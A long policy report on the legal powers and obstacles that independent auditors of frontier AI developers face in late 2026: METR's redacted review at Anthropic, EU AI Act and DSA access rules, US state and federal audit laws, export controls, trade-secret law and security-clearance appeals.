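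METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and showed that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

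Anthropic had earlier published this estimate as about 1.7, and adding its more recent internal models raised it to about 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty. The blog's larger point is that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate, but the unreleased models made that argument much harder to sustain.

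METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

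This shows that access made a difference, because someone who read only the public report would have come away with a different picture. It also counts in Anthropic's favour that the company gave METR the material that contradicted its public account and let METR say so, in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public. Investors would have had little reason to welcome the news that its risk report had understated something, even if they might have been pleased to hear how fast the company was improving its product.

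Anthropic was much stricter about the evidence. It had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

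The missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow the acceleration. This is a serious loss because the risk depends heavily on whether the acceleration continues. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. The redactions prevented other experts, who might have interpreted the evidence differently, from examining it.

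The published parts show how much interpretation can matter. When METR included models from all developers in its main measurement, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can debate these explanations because METR was able to publish the numbers.

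Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the danger METR was worried about. This is a better argument than ordinary trade secrecy, although the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. But it applies only to publication, and Anthropic could have shown the evidence in confidence to a second group of experts without revealing it to other developers.

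McCandlish said this project had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. So the looser rule, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public, doesn't show how the company will treat reports by the six METR staff who received employee-like access in October. Their agreement limits redactions to narrow categories, but if one of those turns out to be information that could speed up a competitor, the next report could lose much the same evidence.

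Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). The company accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard for others to verify.

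## Whether the law obliges developers to let auditors in

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI in the EU or the United States gives an independent auditor the power to choose a developer and demand access. The European Commission has more power than an auditor. Anthropic declined to show a parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report, but the Commission could demand it if it needed the report to check whether Anthropic was complying with the EU's AI Act, and could fine the company for refusing.

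| Instrument | Who can demand access | To what | What the developer can object to or restrict | Who decides a dispute | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | European Commission, which can appoint outside experts | Documents and the model, up to the level employees have | Can challenge an expert's qualifications or independence, or ask for more time | Commission, then EU courts | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
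| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 (online platforms) | National regulator, for a researcher it has vetted | Data for research on systemic risks | Can seek changes on two grounds, within 15 days | Regulator, then courts | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Auditor hired by the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Can set security and confidentiality rules | Attorney general can seek penalties | Civil penalties |
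| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whatever the developer offers | Can refuse | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) | Auditor or licensed verifier hired by the developer | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | Can set security rules, such as on-site review | Federal and participating state attorneys general can seek penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
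| White House Accord | Nobody | Not specified | Can refuse | Nobody | No legal penalty |

### The European Commission's power to evaluate a model

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that a developer of general-purpose AI has to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission's scientific panel, which advises on general-purpose AI, can ask the Commission to make such a request. Under the Commission's rules, panel members should be independent of every AI provider.

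The European Commission's *Article 92*, in the official text as of 27 July 2026, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. It also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk, particularly after the scientific panel has raised an alert. The AI Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

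Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

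On paper this includes white-box access. However, neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions interviewing staff or reading their messages. The Commission could send written questions under Article 91, but engineers are unlikely to admit doubts in answers that the company's lawyers will check.

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market. One of its recitals excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That could put some unreleased models outside the Commission's authority, although METR's work at Anthropic showed how important evidence from such models can be.

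### How the Commission picks its experts

The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure. It must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the candidate has had contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain appropriate security. The regulation does not require a security clearance or EU citizenship, though a call can set its own selection criteria.

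A developer can submit "reasoned observations" arguing that an expert lacks the expertise, independence or objectivity that the Act requires, but disliking what the expert has published is not a ground for objection. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" the developer's claim, which is a high standard. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

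The independence test could cause a different problem by excluding experienced auditors. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Commission would have to take into account before appointing anyone from METR. It could still appoint the candidate, but if it treated such contracts as disqualifying, it would lose the auditors with the most experience of frontier models.

### What refusing the Commission would cost

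Article 101 of the AI Act lists failure to give access among the grounds for a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine for blocking a pre-launch evaluation would probably arrive well after the launch.

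The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures that keep a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act covers. Under Article 93, it can also ask a developer to reduce a risk. According to a recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024), an unofficial copy of EU legislation, the available measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

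A developer therefore has good reason to cooperate once the Commission asks, but nobody can make the Commission ask. An outside auditor who suspects that a model hides its mistakes can alert officials and hope they act. An auditor who joins the evaluation as an appointed expert works for the Commission under a duty of secrecy, and the regulation gives the auditor no right to publish the findings. METR had narrower access at Anthropic but could tell the public its main conclusions.

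The EU rules handle disputes over secrecy better than the private contracts do. METR, for example, had nobody to appeal to over Anthropic's redactions. In EU proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document and describe each thing it has removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. The Commission can also overrule the company if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but must first give the company a week to object.

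### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to testing their models for systemic risks and to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too.

The Code has two exceptions. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any.

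To qualify, an evaluator must have relevant expertise and technical skill, have appropriate security, and agree to protect confidential information. Any auditor can read these conditions and try to meet them, which is better than depending on a developer's private judgment. But the signatory decides who meets them. It could open a call on terms that no serious auditor would accept, reject the few who apply, and then rely on the second exception. The AI Office could question whether the search was genuine, but rejected applicants have no formal appeal.

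The Code offers more to researchers who study a model after release. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the signatory's disclosure procedures, which should not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and others requested in 2024, with a time limit added.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act but can propose its own way of doing so. Breaking a commitment in the Code carries no separate fine, though the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the size of a fine under Article 101.

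### How researchers get data from online platforms

The EU already has a procedure for putting an outsider that a company did not choose in front of the company's internal data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It works as follows:

1. A researcher applies for specific data to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established. For many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland.
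2. The coordinator vets the researcher, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to protect the data. The researcher must also need the data to study systemic risks or the platform's response to them, and must promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the researcher passes, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request with a deadline for giving access.
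4. The platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can do so only because it does not have the data, or because access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.
5. A platform that asks for an amendment must propose at least one alternative that is still appropriate and sufficient for the research.
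6. The coordinator decides within 15 days. It can amend the request or leave it as it was.

Suppose a researcher wants records showing which videos a platform recommended to teenagers. The platform might object that the raw logs would reveal its ranking formula, and offer to let the researcher analyse them on the platform's computers. The coordinator could accept this if it would answer the research question, but should reject an offer of a few summary charts that wouldn't answer it.

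The same test would help in an AI audit. A developer worried about its training records could offer a viewing room, but it could not offer a chat window instead if the evidence was in the records. The developer would have a fair chance to protect its secrets, but it could not object to the auditor personally, because both permitted grounds for objecting concern the data.

Article 40 would need changes before it suited frontier models. A supplementary Commission regulation of 2025 gives the coordinator 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide on an application, and an objection from the platform can then add up to 30 days. In that time a developer could release the model that the auditor wanted to test. The rules on who qualifies would also exclude many AI auditors. A non-profit such as METR might count as a research organisation, but Faculty, a commercial firm, would struggle to show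 that it is independent of commercial interests.

The coordinator also decides who gets access, and a researcher it does not approve gets no data through this procedure. Researchers are still better off than if they had to ask the company, because the coordinator must apply the law's conditions and has no secrets of its own in the data. Platforms that break the rules risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for hindering researchers' access to public data. The duty to provide that access comes from a separate paragraph of Article 40, so the fine is only indirect evidence of how well the vetting procedure works.

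### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in the summer of 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must retain an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

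The developer must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must also follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements, and the developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, according to DLA Piper (2026).

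An Illinois audit would fill the clearest gap in OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, because the auditor would have to check whether a developer had followed its published safety framework. An engineer's note that a promised test never took place would be directly relevant to that check.

The same focus limits the auditor's access. An auditor might need training data to find out whether a model has hidden aims, but a developer could argue that the auditor does not reasonably need it to check compliance with a framework. If they disagree, the auditor can complain to the state. Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the state laws indicates that the attorney general pursues penalties and that Illinois, like New York, expressly bars private lawsuits. An engagement could therefore end before the state enforces the auditor's right to the evidence.

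Illinois also lets the developer choose among competent auditors. To prevent collusion, it bans audits where either side has a financial interest in the other, and bans payment that depends on the result. Those rules would disqualify an auditor that owned shares in the developer. It is less clear that they would disqualify Faculty, whose parent company promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, because a sales partnership is not obviously a financial interest "in" Anthropic. A lenient auditor with no such ties could easily meet the rules.

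The Illinois law also gives employees some protection. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates to the person who reported, and covered employees can use the attorney general's hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). After OpenAI's dismissals in October, these protections matter to anyone an auditor wants to interview, though a state hotline doesn't guarantee that an employee can answer an auditor's questions frankly.

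### California and New York stop short of audits

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The organizations may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the outcome. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending them for reasons such as misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

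None of this obliges a developer to let a designated organisation in. SB 813 states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire one or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. The law does offer a mild incentive to be audited, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

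The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together the two laws could make it harder for a developer to dismiss an unfamiliar auditor as unqualified, and could help developers in Illinois find a competent auditor. But a developer can turn down a registered, state-designated auditor as freely as before.

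New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets safety and reporting duties for frontier developers but does not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's main frontier safety law, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, does not require them either. People in either state can learn what a company has promised, but an outside check on whether it kept the promise depends on the company inviting someone in.

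### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises rather than legal obligations. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirement.

The companies commit to four layers of oversight: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could do this without a mandate to ask whether the controls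 were the right ones.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and the companies are to develop standards together. A company could satisfy the wording with a two-week review by a consultant of its choice. But the signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, which would be hard to reconcile with a later claim that outside audits are unworkable.

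### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had already drafted such a law. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills, and its frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

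*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would create two kinds of audit. One is an annual check that a large frontier developer follows its own safety framework, which would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would get "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. This would give the auditor a statutory basis for asking to interview engineers, which Apollo did not have at OpenAI.

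The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to assess them continuously. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the same office, describes access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

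The developer could impose security rules on the annual auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The bill's examples include bans on taking notes or removing copies, and a requirement to read documents on the premises. These are reasonable ways to prevent leaks, but a company could also use them to obstruct an auditor. A right of access would be nearly useless to someone who had to check 10,000 pages of training records without taking notes. Neither the audit clause nor the sponsors' summary provides a quick way to challenge such a rule.

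Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day are the main deterrent. A company that withheld one set of records from its auditor for the 30 days before a launch would risk a penalty of up to $30 million. A developer that has spent $10 billion on AI might accept that penalty to avoid an embarrassing discovery.

The developer would still hire the auditor or verifier, but the bill would discourage verifiers from selling easy approvals. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, a Commerce Department official would grant and revoke the licences. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but doesn't mention independence from the government, which buys the industry's models.

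The bill is stricter about redactions than the terms of METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI. A developer that redacted a published audit report would have to describe the kind of information removed, give a reason and send the unredacted version to the Commerce Department. The drafting needs correcting, though, because the audit clause provides for sending officials a redacted copy.

As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law and was still being revised. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, overriding Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November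 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a stronger bill. But bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so supporters of this one will have to reintroduce it unless it passes in December.

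### Export rules and the London auditor

Sometimes the law hinders a developer that wants to let an auditor in. For example, a British researcher at a London non-profit might agree with a Californian developer to examine an unreleased model. She would want to send it prompts, read the training code and, if possible, study the weights.

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technology or source code from California to an auditor in London is an export. Flying the auditor to San Francisco does not avoid this, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This applies whether the auditor copies a file, reads it on a screen or hears an engineer explain it. Foreigners with US permanent residence are exempt.

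Whether a developer needs a licence to export technology depends on what the technology is and where it is going, and much commercial technology can go to Britain without one. Prompting a model is also unlikely to cause legal difficulty if the answers don't reveal controlled technology. The risk grows with deeper access, so the law particularly hinders audits that could reveal more about a model.

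If her colleague is a Chinese citizen and the training code is controlled, showing it to him in London can count as sending it on to China, which is much more tightly restricted. The developer might then have to give two members of the same team different access, even though it trusts them equally. Choosing an all-British team would solve the legal problem but could exclude the best specialist.

The Commerce Department decides licence applications together with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The regulations give the agencies 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, though some steps don't count toward that limit. The auditor can't apply herself, because an application to export from the United States has to come from someone in the country, normally the developer. A developer that no longer wanted the audit could therefore delay it by taking a long time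 to apply.

If the government refused, she would have little recourse, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which courts usually review federal agencies. The developer is unlikely to risk a violation, since wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

The rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. The June 2026 order was even more abrupt. According to De Mooy, it shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. An evaluator with two weeks to test one of those models could have lost all of that time, even though Anthropic had not chosen to cut off access. Because a shutdown stops American auditors too, this episode is weaker evidence about the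 risks to foreign auditors in particular.

The FRONTIER Act would limit some orders of this kind by making its own emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would require written reasons, expiry dates and court review. The government could still issue an export order for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

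US export rules could conflict with European law. If the Commission demanded a model's weights for its experts in Brussels while a US order prohibited their export, the developer would face a fine in Europe for refusing and possible prosecution in the United States for complying. The EU's implementing regulation has no exception for foreign export controls. The developer could ask for more time, which the Commission could refuse.

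### Trade-secret law

Trade-secret law is a smaller obstacle. It penalises people who take a secret by improper means or disclose it in breach of a duty, but it does not stop a company from sharing its own secrets. The company must take reasonable measures to preserve secrecy to keep its legal protection, and showing the London researcher its training methods without a confidentiality agreement could put that protection at risk. Developers therefore have a sound legal reason to insist on a confidentiality agreement, but no similar reason to insist on a particular auditor.

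Secrets that belong to others are harder to disclose. A developer's files may contain a data supplier's licensed collection, a chipmaker's unpublished designs or a customer's code, all covered by contracts that forbid sharing. The developer might need permission from several companies before an auditor could see everything relevant. It could write an exception for auditors into new contracts, but it can't change existing ones on its own.

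The researcher also takes a legal risk if she finds something alarming. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect publication, and a dangerous model may be legal. The Act would protect her if she took evidence of a suspected crime in confidence to an official in Washington, but probably not if she took the same evidence to the UK's AI Security Institute.

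## Whether a refused security clearance can be challenged

When the US government refuses an auditor a security clearance, the auditor can usually appeal within the government. Persuading a court to overturn the refusal is much harder, because American judges generally won't decide whether someone can be trusted with secrets. Britain offers an appeal to an independent panel, but not to job applicants.

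As of December 2026, no AI auditor appears to have challenged a refused clearance in a reported case. Predictions of how a court would treat such a challenge have to be based on cases about engineers, intelligence staff and lawyers. Few audits have needed classified evidence so far, though the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 could change that.

### How an auditor gets an American clearance

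President Clinton set out the basic process in *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register. For an auditor it would work like this:

1. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, sponsors the auditor. Nobody can apply alone, and an agency may request a clearance only for someone with a demonstrated, foreseeable need for access.
2. Investigators check the auditor's background. The auditor must agree in writing to let them see financial, credit and foreign travel records in certain circumstances, such as unexplained wealth.
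3. Officials called adjudicators weigh the results against a common set of guidelines.
4. If they approve, the auditor becomes eligible for information up to a certain level and signs a non-disclosure agreement.
5. Someone who already holds a particular piece of classified information decides whether the auditor needs to know it.

The Director of National Intelligence signed the current guidelines in December 2016, and they took effect in June 2017. They cover thirteen subjects: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Adjudicators are supposed to consider the whole person, so a problem under one guideline doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. But the order requires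 them to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

Some of the guidelines apply to an auditor's ordinary work. "Protected information" includes companies' proprietary information, so a developer's complaint that an auditor had leaked its secrets could count against the auditor's clearance. Under the guideline on outside activities, working for an organisation that publishes analysis of defence or protected technology is a possible concern. An adjudicator might have real doubts about an auditor on these grounds, or could cite them to hide a political motive.

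The order's definition of need to know could be a bigger obstacle. The recipient must need the information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An auditor working for CAISI, the government's testing center, would easily meet that test, but one hired by a developer to write a public report might not, however trustworthy.

Foreign auditors are further restricted because the order normally limits clearances to US citizens. An agency can make an exception for a foreigner with special expertise if it has compelling reasons and can investigate the last ten years of the person's life. The foreigner can still see only what the United States would be willing to release to that person's country. A British specialist in biological weapons might therefore be allowed to work on one classified project but not another.

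### Eight months for a Top Secret clearance

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of this work. In the quarter from April to June 2026, an initial clearance for a contractor's employee took an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Adjudication took longer than investigation at both levels. For Top Secret, the investigation took 97 days and adjudication took 126.

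The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives lower official figures for the same quarter, 60 days for Top Secret investigations and 40 for Secret, because it excludes adjudication and the slowest tenth of cases, which may well include many applicants with relatives or work abroad. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret clearances in the last quarter of 2025, but that figure also left out the slowest tenth, so the rise to 243 days doesn't prove that the wait has grown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the government's timing data insufficiently reliable.

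All of these times are far too long for an audit before release. An auditor who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the first day of a 30-day government review under Executive Order 14409 would get an answer, on average, about seven months after the review ended. Waits may get longer, since the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter.

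Executive Order 12968 allows temporary access before the investigation ends, but only in exceptional circumstances and for identified categories of information. Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much quicker. Within the Department of War, moving an already vetted person to a new organisation takes about two days. An agency in a hurry would naturally turn to defence contractors and former officials, and a university team could lose the work without ever being refused a clearance.

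### Foreign staff, foreign donors and facility clearances

An organisation that wants to keep classified material on its own premises needs a facility clearance as well. Under the federal rules for contractors, it must be organised under US law, have a sponsor with a contract that requires access, and get its most senior managers cleared. A London non-profit couldn't qualify, so it would have to rely on a British clearance and on the security agreement between the two governments.

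An American non-profit could still have trouble if it has foreign connections. The rules treat it as under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information, whether or not that power has been used. Applicants have to disclose, among other things, any non-citizens on their board or in management, any foreign person who provides 5% or more of their revenue, and foreign revenue that totals 30% or more.

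Suppose a non-profit with an annual income of $10 million takes $600,000 from a British foundation and has a Canadian director. It would have to disclose both. The government might accept a board resolution that excludes the foreign parties from classified work, or it might demand changes to how the board is run. In the most serious cases, where a foreign owner controls an organisation, cleared Americans have to take over the owner's voting rights.

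These rules protect against a real danger, since a hostile state could fund an auditor to learn what American agencies know. But they also make it harder for auditors to stay independent of developers. An auditor that refuses developers' money, as METR does for its risk assessments, has fewer possible funders, and each large foreign donor makes a facility clearance harder to get.

An organisation also has less protection than an individual if it fails to get a clearance. The contractor rules don't provide a hearing like the one available to an individual, and if no agency will sponsor the organisation, there is no refusal to appeal.

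### Appealing inside the government

If an agency decides that someone does not meet its standards for a clearance, Executive Order 12968 requires it to provide:

- a written explanation, as detailed as national security allows
- the documents behind the decision, on request, to the extent that freedom of information and privacy law would release them
- a chance to reply in writing, with the help of a lawyer at the person's own expense
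- a chance to appear in person before an official who did not carry out the investigation
- an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

An auditor employed by a defence contractor would normally get a process closer to a trial. Executive Order 10865 of 1960 provides for a hearing and, with exceptions, the right to cross-examine witnesses against them. Pentagon administrative judges hold these hearings. Intelligence agencies handle their own appeals over access to their most restricted material, which could include some of the NSA's AI work.

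Under Executive Order 12968, the agency's head can decide the appeal personally, and can withhold a step of the procedure by certifying that providing it would damage national security by revealing classified information. The head can also bypass the whole procedure after determining that following it would be inconsistent with national security. The order makes such determinations "conclusive" and states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

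An agency could exclude an auditor more quietly by deciding that she doesn't need access. The order allows appeals against a finding that a person falls short of the security standards, but it makes a decision that the person doesn't need access conclusive. An agency annoyed by an auditor's critical report could therefore say that the project no longer required her, which would leave no security finding on her record for her to appeal.

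Congress has put some of these protections into law, in a statute whose text ProPublica reproduces. It requires minimum standards for giving people reasons and a chance to respond before a final refusal. But it refers to "employees in the executive branch", which doesn't obviously include someone who works for a non-profit, and it leaves agency heads a similar power to bypass the process. An outside auditor depends mainly on executive orders, which a president can rewrite.

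Courts may still require an agency to hear an appeal that its own rules promise. *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court required the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let dismissed intelligence officers appeal. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*. The officers had lost their jobs over diversity work, not clearances, but ordering an agency to hold a hearing is a smaller step for a judge than deciding its outcome.

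### Why courts defer

The Supreme Court's first major clearance case went against the government. William Greene was an aeronautical engineer at a Navy contractor. The government revoked his clearance over alleged links to Communists, partly on the word of informants he could not question, and his company let him go. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised a process that denied him the chance to confront his accusers. It didn't decide whether the Constitution would have allowed such a process. President Eisenhower responded with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractors' employees a hearing, with some exceptions.

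An auditor could use *Greene* to argue that an agency had gone beyond its authority, for example by relying on a developer's secret accusation when no rule allowed that. The case wouldn't help much against an agency that had followed the rules but reached an unfair conclusion.

The main obstacle to challenging a refused clearance in the United States is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine base, because of his criminal convictions and past drinking, and then removed him from his job. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' cases. As National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* explains, the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision without clear authorisation from Congress. A clearance decision involves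 predicting whether someone might compromise secrets, and the Court thought the agency responsible for those secrets was better placed to make that prediction.

*Egan* concerned an administrative board, but courts have since applied its reasoning to their own review, including in cases where the agency never formally refused a clearance. In 2022 an appeals court dismissed a discrimination claim by a man whose application the CIA had stopped processing, because the agency's doubts about him amounted to the same kind of prediction. In April 2026 another appeals court rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). An auditor whose application was left undecided until after a model's launch would probably also lose a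 court challenge.

The case for deference is strong when an agency is worried about something like an auditor's brother in a foreign army. A judge has no better way to assess that risk than the agency does, and a mistake could expose sources. The case is much weaker when the evidence suggests that an official wanted to punish an auditor for a report. Judges assess motives all the time, and they don't need expertise in espionage to do it. But an official who acted out of spite will usually give a security reason, and the judge may have to examine it to find out whether it was the real one.

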